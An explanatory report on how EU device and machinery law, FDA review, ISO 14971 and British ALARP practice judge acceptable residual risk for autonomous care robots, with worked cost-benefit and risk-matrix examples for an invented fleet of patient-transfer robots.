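# Acceptable residual risk for autonomous care robots under medical device and machinery regulation

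## Care robots, harm and the laws that apply

Care robots work on or near patients and residents. They include surgical robots, robots that move a person from bed to chair, and robots that carry linen and meals along a ward corridor. An autonomous care robot performs at least part of its task without a person steering each movement. Residual risk is the risk of harm that remains after the maker has applied all its safety measures. A machine that lifts, treats or moves among people always has some residual risk, so someone has to judge whether that risk is acceptable before a care robot is used.

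In the European Union, medical device law and machinery law govern the judgement of whether a care robot's residual risk is acceptable. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) makes that judgement for medical devices. The three regimes share most of their vocabulary but apply it quite differently.

### Harm, hazard and risk

Device makers take their terms from ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices. The vendor Scilife lists the standard's definitions. Harm is injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and a hazardous situation is a circumstance that exposes people, property or the environment to a hazard. Severity measures how bad the possible consequences are. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, and residual risk is the risk that remains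 after control measures are in place.

When a robot lifts a resident out of bed, the height of the lift is a hazard even if nothing goes wrong. If the grip begins to slip with the resident a metre above the floor, that is a hazardous situation, but not yet harm, because the resident may land on the mattress. A broken hip is harm, and is much more severe than a bruise. A second strap would make a fall less probable, and a padded floor would make any injury less severe. The residual risk is the risk that remains after both measures are taken.

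EU legislators define risk in nearly the same way. In *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), the Medical Device Regulation (MDR), risk is again the probability of harm combined with its severity. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, uses a similar definition but limits harm to injury and damage to health. Neither definition contains a number or a rule for combining probability and severity, so somebody still has to decide whether a one-in-a-thousand chance of a bruise is worse than a one-in-a-million chance of death.

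### Who decides that a risk is acceptable

The manufacturer is the first to decide whether a robot's residual risk is acceptable. Under the Machinery Regulation, it must identify the hazards, estimate each risk, decide whether it needs reducing, and design the machine accordingly. It then signs a declaration of conformity and affixes the CE marking, which indicates that the product meets EU law. "Manufacturer" means whoever markets the robot under its own name, even if another firm built it. A hospital that builds a delivery robot and uses it in its own corridors also counts as a manufacturer.

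For most classes of medical device, a notified body, an independent organisation designated by the authorities, checks the manufacturer's work before sale. The Medical Device Coordination Group's *Guidance on classification of medical devices* (2021) explains that the classes run from I through IIa and IIb to III, with more checking for higher classes. The group consists of representatives of the member states, and its guidance is not binding. The guidance places patient hoists in class I, along with electric wheelchairs and hospital beds, under a fallback rule for powered devices that no other rule covers. By analogy, a robot that does a hoist's work would also be in class I, as would the software that drives it, because such software takes the device's class. Manufacturers of class I devices generally declare conformity without a notified body, except for sterile devices, devices that measure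 and reusable surgical instruments. So a robot that works out for itself how to hold a frail person could reach nursing homes with no more outside checking under device law than a hoist with a hand control. The guidance does not discuss such robots, and a stricter rule might apply if the maker also claimed some therapeutic effect. An April 2026 revision of the guidance seems not to change this. NSF's *Revised MDCG classification and borderline guidance* (2026) describes mostly clarifications and does not include the fallback rule among the changes it highlights.

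European authorities mostly assess products after they go on sale, whereas the FDA itself reviews many devices before they reach the market. Under the Machinery Regulation, if a national authority finds that a machine meets every requirement but still endangers people, the authority must make the company remove the danger, withdraw the machine or recall it.

That leaves the hospital or care home, which employs the people who work beside the robot. EU product law leaves the employer's duties largely to the member states. They may set rules to protect workers and others while a machine is being installed or used, provided the rules do not allow changes to the machine that conflict with the Machinery Regulation. The MDR also does not affect national law on the organisation of care, including rules on which professionals may use a device. The employer controls conditions that the manufacturer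 can only assume, such as how many carers work the night shift, whether the floor is level, and which residents are too heavy or too agitated for the machine. It takes on the residual risk left by the manufacturer, plus any risk from its own building and staffing.

### Learning and autonomy

All of these judges have to predict how the robot will behave, and how they can do so depends partly on where its behaviour comes from. In a fixed program, engineers have written rules that can be read. Learned behaviour comes from a model trained on data, and no engineer wrote down the rule that the model follows. *Autonomous Decision-making in Medical Devices* (Agler, 2026), a presentation from inside the FDA, gives the example of Moon Surgical's Maestro system. Its machine-learning software recognises surgical instruments in the camera image, tracks them, and moves the camera by itself to keep a chosen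 instrument in the centre.

A robot's learned behaviour may stay fixed after sale, or it may be adaptive, meaning that it keeps changing in use through retraining or continuous learning. The legal scholar Mahler (2024), in *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework*, describes a robot that learns by trial and error and gets better at avoiding obstacles with experience. By June, such a robot on the ward differs a little from the one its manufacturer assessed in January. The Machinery Regulation uses the term "self-evolving behaviour", and lawyers disagree about whether it includes models that the manufacturer froze before sale.

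Mahler rightly distinguishes learning from autonomy. Autonomy concerns whether a human intervenes while the robot acts. An implanted heart device that detects and corrects an abnormal rhythm does so without human approval, yet it can run on fixed rules. Maestro uses learned models for the fairly modest task of pointing a camera while a surgeon operates.

The best-known scale of autonomy for medical robots comes from an editorial, *Medical robotics* (Yang, Cambias and colleagues, 2017). The editorial offered six levels as "one possible framework" because carmakers had such a scale and medical robotics did not.

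| Level | Division of work | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0, no autonomy | The robot follows the user's commands | Remote-controlled surgical robot that scales down the surgeon's hand movements |
| 1, robot assistance | The human keeps continuous control while the robot guides or steadies | Surgical robot that keeps a tool within set boundaries |
| 2, task autonomy | The human starts a specific task, the robot performs it, the human watches and can intervene | Suturing along a line the surgeon has marked |
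| 3, conditional autonomy | The robot generates strategies; the human picks or approves one | Surgical robot that carries out an approved plan without close oversight |
| 4, high autonomy | The robot makes medical decisions under a qualified doctor's supervision | A "robotic resident" working under a senior surgeon |
| 5, full autonomy | The robot needs no human | A robot that performs an entire operation (science fiction, the editorial noted in 2017) |

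The step from Level 1 to Level 2 matters most for robots that handle people. At Level 1 a person operates the controls throughout, while at Level 2 the person starts the task and then has to notice in time if something goes wrong. Yang and colleagues expected the risk of harmful malfunctions to rise as human oversight falls, but they argued this from general considerations, not accident data. Agler describes some ways this could happen: a machine may carry out an error before anyone can interrupt it, clinicians may defer to it when it is wrong, and operators with less to do may lose track of the patient's state. She also lists about as many benefits, including more consistent performance and fewer errors from tired staff. Whether the benefits outweigh the risks has to be measured for each robot.

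A robot's autonomy level does not measure its risk. Yang and colleagues pointed out that Level 3 can mean very different things for a home-assistance robot and a surgical one. Delivery robots are hard to classify on this scale. One may roam a hospital unsupervised all night, which suggests Level 4 or 5, but it never makes a medical decision. At the top of the scale, a robot that makes medical decisions is arguably practising medicine, and the FDA regulates devices but leaves medical practice to the profession. The editorial raised the possibility that the FDA could certify the robot's design and the medical profession could license the robot, much as it licenses surgeons.

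### How the intended purpose selects the law

In the EU, a robot is a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for one of a list of medical purposes, including treating disease, compensating for an injury or disability, and modifying the anatomy. Whether the robot learns or acts autonomously does not decide this. The evidence of the manufacturer's intention is what it has written on the label, in the instructions, in sales material and in the clinical evaluation, which is its assessment of the clinical data on the device. A company that advertises a robot as a help for paralysed patients therefore cannot avoid the medical device rules by calling it a general-purpose lifter in the manual.

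The machinery definition, by contrast, depends on what the product is. It covers an assembly of linked parts, at least one of which moves, that has a drive system and is joined together for a specific application. As Mahler observes, practically every physical robot fits unless an exclusion applies. One exclusion covers many household appliances, which could matter for robots sold into private homes.

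A surgical robot treats disease and modifies anatomy, so it is a medical device. A patient-transfer robot is also a medical device if its maker sells it to move people who cannot move themselves, because it compensates for a disability. The official guidance treats ordinary patient hoists as medical devices too. A hospital delivery robot that carries linen and meals has no medical purpose, so under these two laws it is only machinery, even though it works in a hospital and may pass more patients in a day than the other two robots combined.

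The same hardware can be regulated as machinery or as a medical device, depending on the manufacturer's intended use. An arm that lifts crates in a warehouse is machinery, but it becomes a medical device if the manufacturer sells it with a padded cradle for lifting disabled residents. If the manufacturer intends one robot for both jobs, the MDR requires it to meet both sets of requirements. The EU's AI Act may also apply to robots whose safety functions rely on machine learning.

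### Devices that are also machines

A transfer robot is both a medical device and a machine whose moving parts could crush a hand. Article 1(12) of the MDR deals with this overlap. If a device is also machinery and presents a hazard relevant under machinery law, it must also meet that law's essential health and safety requirements, to the extent that these are more specific than the MDR's own design and manufacture requirements in Chapter II of Annex I. The article still cites the 2006 Machinery Directive, but the Machinery Regulation replaces that directive from 20 January 2027, and references to the directive will then count as references to the regulation. The Machinery Regulation, in turn, does not apply to risks that more specific EU legislation covers.

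The European Commission's *Interpretation of the relation between the revised Directives* (2009) is a non-binding paper on how to apply an almost identical clause in the MDR's predecessors. The Commission's services concluded that the manufacturer has to go through the machinery annex hazard by hazard. If a hazard is relevant to the device, and device law has no matching requirement or only a vaguer one, the machinery requirement applies. For example, the machinery annex required designers to make it impossible to fit parts the wrong way round or, failing that, to mark the parts. The device directives of the time had no equivalent, so device makers had to follow the machinery rule. The MDR now has its own rule on fitting errors, so the comparison needs redoing whenever either law changes. For a transfer robot today, the obvious place to look is the machinery annex's chapter on machines that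 lift people.

Two further conclusions in the 2009 paper bear on residual risk. The device goes through a single conformity assessment, under medical device law, and the risk assessment is that law's risk-benefit analysis, even for machinery hazards.

The European Commission's reading probably still holds under the MDR, although only one of its two reasons still applies. The clause continues to refer only to the machinery directive's annex of requirements, not to the directive as a whole. The Commission's other reason was that the clause sat among the essential requirements and not in the article on scope, but it is now in Article 1 of the MDR, which is the article on scope. The new wording supports the reading slightly. The old clause compared machinery requirements with the whole of the device annex, whereas Article 1(12) compares them only with Chapter II. The general duty to weigh risks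 against benefits is in Chapter I, so a more specific machinery rule has no obvious way to displace it.

The Commission proposed a revision of the MDR in December 2025, but the text held by the Council of the European Union leaves this clause unchanged, though it alters several other paragraphs of Article 1. Parliament aims to vote on its position in early 2027, according to a Council progress report (Council of the European Union, 2026).

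### An invented fleet of transfer robots

The following invented example provides numbers for comparing the frameworks. A manufacturer has 1,000 patient-transfer robots in use in nursing homes. A carer starts each transfer and stands by while the robot performs it, which is Level 2. Each day, a robot makes 8 transfers and is powered on for 16 hours.

| | One robot, per year | Whole fleet, per year |
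|---|---|---|
| Transfers | 2,920 | 2,920,000 |
| Powered hours | 5,840 | 5,840,000 |

If, for illustration, one transfer in a million injures the resident, the fleet injures about three people a year. Since a robot is powered for two hours per transfer, the same risk is one injury in two million powered hours, or 5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is the form an engineer who works with failure rates would want. A nursing home with five robots makes 14,600 transfers a year and could expect one injury in about 68 years. Its manager would very likely never see an injury and would think the robot perfectly safe, while the manufacturer would receive several injury reports a year.

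Deciding whether one in a million is good enough requires a criterion for acceptable risk as well as arithmetic. Agler tells developers to reduce the new risks of autonomy "to an acceptable level" but gives no figure. The European Union requires a medical device's risks to be acceptable when weighed against its benefits, and ISO similarly describes its own standard as balancing residual risks against the clinical benefits the manufacturer anticipates. The general principles of the Machinery Regulation require the manufacturer to eliminate hazards or, where that is impossible, to minimise the risks, and they do not mention benefit. Other frameworks consider the cost of the next safety measure or set a fixed ceiling on failures per hour. Judging the invented fleet under any of these frameworks means deciding how small the remaining probability of harm must be and what to compare it with.

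## ALARP and the cost test for further safety measures

Under British workplace safety law, an employer may stop adding safety measures when the next one would cost far more than the reduction in risk is worth. Engineers call this test ALARP, for "as low as reasonably practicable". It comes from a case about a coal mine, and the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, later added numerical guidelines.

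### From a mine roof to a care home

The Court of Appeal's decision in *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949) concerned mine owners' duty under the Coal Mines Act 1911 to secure the roof and sides of every tunnel along which miners travelled. According to a case summary by CASCAIDr (2017), a charity that advises on social care law, an owner who breached this duty could escape liability only by proving that avoiding the breach was not "reasonably practicable". Lord Justice Asquith interpreted the phrase as requiring the owner to weigh the risk against the money, time or trouble needed to avert it. Only a "gross disproportion" between the two excuses the owner, so the owner must still take a measure whose burden somewhat exceeds its benefit.

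The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 limits most of its duties with the phrase "so far as is reasonably practicable". HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* treats that phrase and ALARP as interchangeable outside formal legal documents, and quotes *Edwards* as the definition. SHP's *Legislation and proportionality*, an article in a magazine for safety professionals, objects that *Edwards* was a personal-injury claim, not a criminal case, and predates the Act.

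Under the 1974 Act, a care home that uses a transfer robot has a duty as an employer to its carers and to others its work may affect, including residents. The Act places a separate duty on companies that design, make or supply equipment for use at work. An employer must manage the risks it can eliminate or control, such as those from its own building and staffing, but a home can't retrain the model that locates the resident's shoulders in a camera image. HSE (2026) has confirmed that employers must also manage the risks from AI in their workplaces.

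Asquith's computation is usually unnecessary for a familiar machine. HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) starts from established good practice, such as a guard over moving parts, and assumes that whoever adopted the practice struck the right balance between cost and risk. Good practice for robots that work close to people is still incomplete. In June 2026, HSE began a project to write Britain's first joint industry guidance on collaborative robots in the workplace. Until that guidance exists, employers and manufacturers are more likely to have to do the calculation themselves.

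### Three regions of risk

*Reducing risks, protecting people* divides risks into three regions and offers annual probabilities of death as guidelines for where the boundaries lie.

| Region | Individual's risk of death per year | HSE's response |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for members of the public | Rules the activity out, barring exceptional reasons, unless someone can reduce the risk |
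| Tolerable | Between those limits and 1 in a million | Allows the activity if the risk is ALARP and periodically reviewed |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Does not usually press for more, though the duty to take reasonably practicable measures remains |

The framework began with nuclear power. Sir Frank Layfield, who led the public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station in the 1980s, recommended that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable risk. HSE responded with *The Tolerability of Risk from Nuclear Power Stations*. According to the consultancy Risktec, HSE chose 1 in 1,000 because high-risk groups in mining, quarrying, demolition and deep-sea fishing already faced a similar risk. HSE set the limit ten times lower for the public, who have a risk imposed on them "in the wider interest ...". It considered 1 in a million extremely small compared with the background risk of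 death, which averages about 1 in 100 per year over a lifetime.

The limit for workers reflects the risk once accepted in the most dangerous trades, and it is very lenient for a care home. In 1999/2000 the actual rate was about 1 in 21,000 in construction and 1 in 389,000 in the service sector. HSE wrote that the upper limits "rarely bite" and called its criteria "merely guidelines". The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025), a report commissioned by the UK government, distinguishes ALARP, which is law, from the tolerability framework, which is the regulators' policy. HSE (2025) has moved the 2001 document to the National Archives and is preparing a web version of the framework, but does not intend to change its principles.

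The safety consultant Nicholls points out that the published limits also cover the combined risk from all hazards, so a robot maker can't claim the whole allowance of 1 in 10,000 for one moving arm when the same resident may also fall in the bathroom or choke at dinner.

### Frail residents

A resident lifted by a robot fits neither of HSE's categories well. She is not a worker, and she is not quite a member of the public bearing a risk for the good of society, because she benefits from the lift herself. This benefit might justify a limit higher than 1 in 10,000, since patients accept far greater risks from surgery.

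Age complicates the comparison with background risk. HSE's figures for 1999 put the annual risk of death at 1 in 36 for men aged 65 to 74, against 1 in 637 for men aged 35 to 44. HSE does not treat a risk as small just because a person's other risks are larger. Doing so could allow a robot to endanger residents more than the carers beside them. When HSE advises on building near chemical plants, it applies separate criteria to hospitals and old people's homes because their occupants are more vulnerable. It also recognises that a hazard with a low average risk can provoke public concern if it falls unfairly on the elderly.

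HSE handles such differences by assessing the risk to a "hypothetical person" with a fixed relation to the hazard, and it defines as many of these people as it needs to cover the exposed groups. For a transfer robot, one would be a carer and another a resident with brittle bones. The calculated risk depends on which person is chosen. Suppose the robot's arm crushes someone to death with a probability of 0.00001 per robot-year, and the victims are always residents. Each robot in the invented fleet makes eight transfers a day. If these serve four residents, who each get up once and go back to bed once, the average resident's risk is 2.5 in a million per year, near the bottom of the tolerable region. A resident who needs all eight transfers faces 10 in a million. Brittle bones would raise the figure further, because the same squeeze is more likely to kill.

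The thresholds have two larger gaps for care robots. They cover only deaths, so they set no limit for broken hips, and they do not account for the benefit to the resident or the danger of the manual lift that the robot replaces. Inspectors can partly make up for this under HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, written for major industrial hazards, by subtracting from a measure's benefit any risk it transfers to other people, to the extent that the duty-holder controls that risk. If a sensor stopped the robot so often that carers went back to lifting by hand, inspectors would subtract the carers' added risk of back injury from the sensor's benefit. This comparison covers only the extra measure, so whether the robot is better for residents than no robot remains a separate judgement. The upper limits serve as a distant backstop for carers, but they are a poor substitute for weighing the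 medical benefit to residents.

### What a sensor is worth

In the tolerable region, the decision depends on the cost of each further measure. To compare that cost with lives, HSE uses the value of a prevented fatality, which was about £1 million in 2001. This means that an average person would pay about £10 to reduce their risk of death by 1 in 100,000; it is not a price on any particular person. HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'*, updated in November 2026, gives £2,264,000 per fatal injury in 2025 prices. Of this, £1,694,000 is the human cost and the rest is financial, including lost production.

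Suppose a contact sensor would halve each robot's yearly risk of causing a fatal crushing, from 0.00001 to 0.000005, for ten years. In 1,000 robots it would prevent 1,000 × 10 × 0.000005 = 0.05 deaths. At a round £2 million per death prevented, that is worth £100,000.

| | £200 sensor | £2,000 sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Cost for 1,000 robots | £200,000 | £2,000,000 |
| Value of deaths prevented | £100,000 | £100,000 |
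| Ratio of cost to benefit | 2 | 20 |
| Cost per death prevented | £4 million | £40 million |

The size of the fleet cancels out, so a home with five robots would get the same ratios. How large a ratio counts as "gross" is less clear. HSE gives no formula in its guide to cost-benefit analysis and wants a judgement in each case. It notes that the courts have given no authoritative guidance on which factors count, but reports rules of thumb from its evidence to the Sizewell B inquiry: costs of up to 3 times the benefits for risks to workers, 2 times for low risks to the public and 10 times for high ones.

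The £200 sensor is almost exactly at the threshold for a low public risk. Its cost-to-benefit ratio is 1.8 using HSE's current figure, which favours fitting it. The ratio rises to 2.4 if only the human cost is counted, on the grounds that most residents have retired. Since the duty-holder has to prove gross disproportion, a manufacturer or home that left the sensor out would be in a weak position. The ratio for the £2,000 sensor exceeds even the factor of 10, so on these figures the law would probably not require it.

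That result could change if the sensor also prevented injuries. In the invented fleet, one transfer in a million injures the resident, or about 29 injuries in ten years. Suppose they are all crush injuries and the sensor prevents half of them. HSE puts the human cost of an injury that keeps a worker off work for a week or more at £28,300. Preventing 14.6 injuries would add about £413,000 to the benefit, and the expensive sensor's ratio of cost to benefit would fall from 20 to just under 4. Broken hips in old people may well deserve a higher value than this average for workers.

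HSE lets a maker count installation, maintenance and lost productivity as costs, including time lost to unnecessary stops, but the maker must subtract savings such as less damage to equipment. The maker's ability to pay is irrelevant. HSE also discounts future benefits at an effective 1.5% a year, which would reduce the benefit here by only about 8%.

The probability of a fatal crushing matters far more. If it were ten times higher than the maker thought, the £2,000 sensor's ratio would be 2, counting only deaths. HSE expects duty-holders to vary such inputs and check whether the conclusion changes, especially when they use the analysis to avoid a measure. It also does not accept a cost-benefit analysis as the only argument, or as a reason to fall below established good practice.

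### Disputes over gross disproportion

The requirement that disproportion be "gross" has also been criticised. In *Baker v Quantum* (2011), a Supreme Court case about employers' duties, one judge called it "an unjustified gloss" on the statute, according to the law firm Burges Salmon's *A proportionate approach to health safety risk*. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce wanted to act on this remark. It argued that ALARP kept forcing risks lower for negligible benefit. For example, the nuclear regulator converted the guideline of 1 in a million into a target radiation dose for the public that is less than a hundredth of what an average person in the UK receives anyway. The taskforce proposed regulations under the 1974 Act that would replace the gross disproportion test with a test of whether a measure is proportionate.

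Under such a test, a care home might no longer need a £200 sensor that brings £100 of benefit, but the government's plans are narrower. In a statement to the UK Parliament in March 2026, it promised an expert panel on the tolerability framework and said it would clarify how proportionality applies "in nuclear". It also intends to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *UK government issues comprehensive reforms on nuclear regulation*. *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026) reports that clarifications of risk definitions were more than 90 days late by the end of September. None of this has yet changed the test for a care home.

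The European Commission claimed that the United Kingdom had breached Directive 89/391, the EU's general law on safety at work, by requiring employers to protect workers only so far as is reasonably practicable. HSE explained at the time that the complaint concerned section 2(1) of the 1974 Act, which sets out the employer's duty to its employees. The Commission accepted that an employer might find some risks too small to need any precautions. But according to extracts reproduced by Global Health Rights, it argued that the employer should still be responsible if an accident happened.

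The European Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court (Third Chamber)* (2007), in case C-127/05, rejected the claim because the directive does not require employers to be liable without fault and the Commission had not shown how the British clause fell short of the directive. The Court did not hold that gross disproportion, the test from *Edwards*, was the right test. The case also concerned employers and workers, so it does not help a manufacturer selling a robot as a medical device in the EU, where cost is not a valid reason to stop reducing risk.

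### Wrong outputs from a learned model

The sensor calculation took the probability of a fatal crushing as given. For a robot that relies on learned behaviour, this probability depends partly on how often the model is wrong and what the robot does as a result. Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?*, propose applying ALARP to such errors; some of them work at HSE. They define model risk as the expected harm from incorrect or misused outputs:

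*R* = Σ Pr(*s*) × Pr(*o* | *s*) × *C*(*d*(*o*), *s*)

Here *s* is the true state of the world, *o* is the model's output, *d*(*o*) is the decision that follows from the output, and *C* is the cost of that decision in that state. The sum runs over every combination of state and output.

Their example is a model that looks for defects in X-ray images of welds, which they tested on 246 images. They compared it with a human inspector, who they assumed makes no mistakes and costs £350 per image, and with a hybrid in which the inspector checks only welds that the model flags for one of the two more serious defects. For a sound weld, the hybrid was cheapest, at about £44. For a defective weld, the inspector was cheapest, because a missed defect could lead to an expensive failure. If the three types of defect are equally common, the hybrid is therefore the best choice only if more than about 84.5%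 of welds are sound.

The model recognised all 60 test images of the most dangerous defect, yet relying on it for such welds still cost more than using the inspector, about £4,500 against £3,350. Because 60 successes can't rule out a miss, the statistical method that Di Francesco and colleagues used gives a chance of about 1 in 64 that the model would classify such a weld as sound. The possible failure is costly enough for that chance to make the model the more expensive option.

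A transfer robot might use a camera model to judge whether a sling is holding the resident securely. Its maker would need to know how often residents sit badly in the sling, which varies between homes. It would also need the model's error rate for bad positions specifically, because a model that is right 99.9% of the time overall could still miss most of them if they are rare. It would then need to know what the robot does after an error, since a slow lift gives the carer time to intervene, and what each outcome costs. The estimates would also have to be very precise. A fatal crushing rate of 0.00001 per robot-year is about one in 290 million transfers, far too rare for a few hundred test images to establish. Because the estimates go out of date, Di Francesco and colleagues want the operator to monitor the model and to review the safety case after retraining or a change in how people use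 it.

Their stopping rule is more lenient than British law. They calculate what better knowledge of the model's reliability would be worth, up to £5,107 for 100 images of welds with the most dangerous defect, and place ALARP at the point where further verification costs more than its benefit. This is a cost-to-benefit ratio of 1, with no allowance for gross disproportion. The rule also concerns the value of information rather than the value of making the robot safer. HSE observed of inspecting critical components that learning more about the probability of a failure does not reduce it unless someone acts on the findings. A manufacturer could therefore still have to fit the £200 sensor even when more testing is not worth the money.

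## How ISO 14971 estimates and accepts risk

ISO 14971 sets out a process for manufacturers of medical devices to find, estimate and reduce risks, and it leaves them to decide how much risk is acceptable. It has no equivalent of HSE's annual limits on the risk of death and no test of gross disproportion. ISO published the current edition in December 2019 and confirmed it in March 2025. Most of the practical detail, including sample scales for probability and severity, is in a companion guide, ISO/TR 24971:2020, which the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Medical Devices* (2023) reproduces in full. Manufacturers need not follow the guide, according to *ISO 14971:2019 Risk Management for Medical Devices* (2019), a set of answers from BSI, the British standards and certification body.

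### The manufacturer's own criteria

Before anyone estimates a risk, the manufacturer's top management must write a policy for setting limits on acceptable risk. The policy must take account of the law, international standards, the generally acknowledged state of the art, and the known concerns of people such as patients and clinicians. The manufacturer uses this policy to set criteria for the device and records them in a risk management plan. The order matters because a team that already knew how often its robot dropped people could choose a limit just above that figure.

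The standard defines safety as freedom from unacceptable risk, so a transfer robot is safe in this sense if it meets criteria that its maker wrote. Product standards and comparisons with other devices can constrain those criteria. Some product standards contain test limits for a hazard, such as the limits on leakage current in IEC 60601-1, the general standard for medical electrical equipment. Under the guide, a manufacturer may presume that a device within those limits has an acceptable risk from that hazard, unless there is evidence to the contrary. BSI adds that a device may fall short of the state of the art if it is more dangerous than the available alternatives without a matching increase in benefit. A robot that broke many more hips than an ordinary hoist would therefore be hard to defend. But if no standard limits how often a robot may lose its grip, the maker has to choose the limit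 itself.

The policy can also state how far to reduce risks. BSI describes ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") as one such policy, not a method of analysing risk. Manufacturers that sell in the EU must instead reduce risks as far as possible.

### From a slipping grip to a broken hip

Risk analysis starts with the intended use: who the patients are, who operates the device, and where. The manufacturer then lists the misuse it can predict from ordinary human behaviour, such as a carer leaving the room during a lift. Next it identifies the hazards and works out which sequences of events could expose someone to them. Van Vroonhoven, who led the working group responsible for the standard, explains in *Risk management for medical devices and the new ISO 14971* that the analysis covers a device that is working normally as well as one with a fault.

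For each hazardous situation, the manufacturer estimates the severity of the possible harm and its probability, *P*. It may split the probability into two factors:

*P* = *P1* × *P2*

*P1* is the probability that the hazardous situation occurs, and *P2* is the probability that it then leads to harm. The guide's example is a device with a live wire under its cover. Someone is exposed only if the insulation cracks (0.01), the insulation falls off (0.1), the user switches the device on (0.1) and the user removes the cover (0.1). Multiplying these gives a *P1* of 1 in 100,000. *P2* is 0.1 for discomfort, 0.01 for a burn and 0.001 for death, so one hazardous situation produces three risks.

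Suppose the grip of the invented transfer robot slips once in 10,000 transfers, and 1 slip in 100 breaks the resident's hip. Then *P1* is 0.0001, *P2* is 0.01, and the probability of a fracture is one in a million per transfer. That is the injury rate assumed earlier, so the fleet breaks about three hips a year. If 1 slip in 1,000 is fatal, the fleet also kills about one resident every three and a half years. The manufacturer has to assess each kind of harm, not only the worst, because a milder injury that happens much more often could be the larger risk.

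Multiplying the probabilities of events to obtain *P1* works only if the events are independent. A maker might calculate that a gripping pad is badly worn in 1 transfer in 1,000 and that the carer misses the first signs of a slip 1 time in 10, which again gives 1 in 10,000. But a short-staffed home may skip its pad inspections and also leave carers too busy to watch the lift. The two failures would then coincide in more than 1 transfer in 10,000.

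When a manufacturer can estimate only one of the two factors, the guide suggests setting the other to 1. If *P2* were unknown, the robot's fracture rate would become 1 in 10,000 transfers, or 292 a year across the fleet. If *P1* were unknown, it would be 29,200 a year. These are worst-case figures, not forecasts. The method helps only when the result is still negligible or so high that the risk clearly needs reducing. For a new device with little data, the guide prefers a rough expert rating to a very uncertain number.

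### One fracture rate in four rows

Many manufacturers enter their estimates in a risk matrix, a grid with severity levels along one side and probability levels along the other. The guide gives five sample probability levels without a unit. A manufacturer may count probability per use, per device, per hour of use or within a population. For the transfer robot, the same fracture rate can fall into four of the five levels, depending on the unit.

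| Level | Sample band | The robot's risk of breaking a hip |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 10⁻³ or more | 2.9 × 10⁻³ per robot-year; 0.95 per year for at least one fracture in the fleet |
| Probable | 10⁻⁴ to just under 10⁻³ | 7.3 × 10⁻⁴ per year for a resident lifted twice a day |
| Occasional | 10⁻⁵ to just under 10⁻⁴ | None of these units |
| Remote | 10⁻⁶ to just under 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁶ per transfer |
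| Improbable | Under 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ per powered hour |

A manufacturer could avoid this problem by choosing the bands and the unit together. If it switched from transfers to robot-years, it would multiply each band's limits by 2,920, and the fracture would stay in the same row. The problem arises when a manufacturer copies the sample bands and then chooses a unit. Powered hours make the risk look lowest because they include the robot's idle time.

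The units also suit different decisions. Someone comparing the robot with a manual lift needs the risk per transfer. The fleet figure shows how many people the product injures, but it rises with sales even if no robot becomes more dangerous.

The choice of column is also debatable. On the guide's sample scale, an injury that needs medical or surgical treatment is "Serious", while a permanent impairment is "Critical". A broken hip could be either, depending on whether the resident walks again.

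### Cox's objection to risk matrices

The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox argued in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps less than a tenth. Very different risks can share a cell. On the guide's sample scale, fracture rates of 1 and 9 in a million transfers are both Remote, but the invented fleet would cause 3 hip fractures a year at the lower rate and 26 at the higher.

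A matrix can also put risks in the wrong order. Suppose a robot causes cuts that need stitches in 11 of every million transfers, and hip fractures that need surgery in 9 of every million. Both injuries are Serious because both need treatment, but the cuts are Occasional and the fractures are Remote, so the matrix ranks the cuts higher. Yet the fleet would cause 32 cuts and 26 hip fractures a year, and almost everyone would consider the fractures the bigger problem.

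Cox found that risk matrices can perform worse than a random ranking when severe harms are rarer than mild ones. This pattern of harm is likely in machines that handle people, since bruises are more common than broken hips. He also pointed out that people have to interpret the categories themselves, so two users can give the same risk opposite ratings.

Defenders of matrices reply that a matrix ranks hazards for attention and does not measure them. The guide partly supports this. A manufacturer that ranks risks with a matrix should justify that matrix for that use, and van Vroonhoven emphasises that a chart is not in itself a set of acceptability criteria. A matrix also lets engineers avoid inventing precise numbers when they have only rough judgements.

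This defence answers the complaint about lost detail, because a coarse ranking may be enough to decide what to examine first. It fails for the cuts and the broken hips, where the ranking itself is wrong, and when the manufacturer accepts a risk because of the cell it falls in. The guide's own three-region example makes it easy to accept risks this way, because it labels some cells unacceptable and others negligible. For risks near the edge of a band, the manufacturer should go back to the underlying estimates.

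Some engineers also do arithmetic with the levels. *A new integrated hybrid technique for risk assessment in human-robot collaboration* describes a method in which experts, lacking data, score the likelihood of a hazardous situation from 1 to 10 and multiply that score by one for severity. An event "expected in the longer term" scores 4, and one possible only in exceptional conditions scores 2. Multiplying these scores therefore counts the first event as exactly twice as likely as the second, though there is no evidence that it is.

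ISO 14971 does not require multiplying probability by severity, although *Normalized risk-based evaluation of machine learning–based classification models* presents the standard's definition of risk that way. *CRAB-H* (Eide and Holt, 2026), a company's draft scheme for certifying care robots, does not combine scores. A robot must reach the required level on every critical ability, so excellent navigation cannot make up for poor fall detection.

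### When nobody can estimate the probability

Engineers can estimate the probability of random faults, such as a worn gripping pad, by measuring how often parts wear out. Software does not wear out, but a mistake in it causes a failure whenever a particular combination of inputs occurs, and stays hidden until then. The guide calls this a systematic fault and notes that experts have not agreed on how to estimate its probability.

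If a manufacturer cannot estimate the probability of harm, it must judge the risk by severity alone. It should then try to prevent the hazardous situation or stop it from leading to harm. If it can do neither, it should make the harm less severe. Judging by severity alone gives every software fault that could break a hip the same rank in the risk matrix, whether it would occur once a week or once a century, and a measure that only makes the fault rarer does not change that rank.

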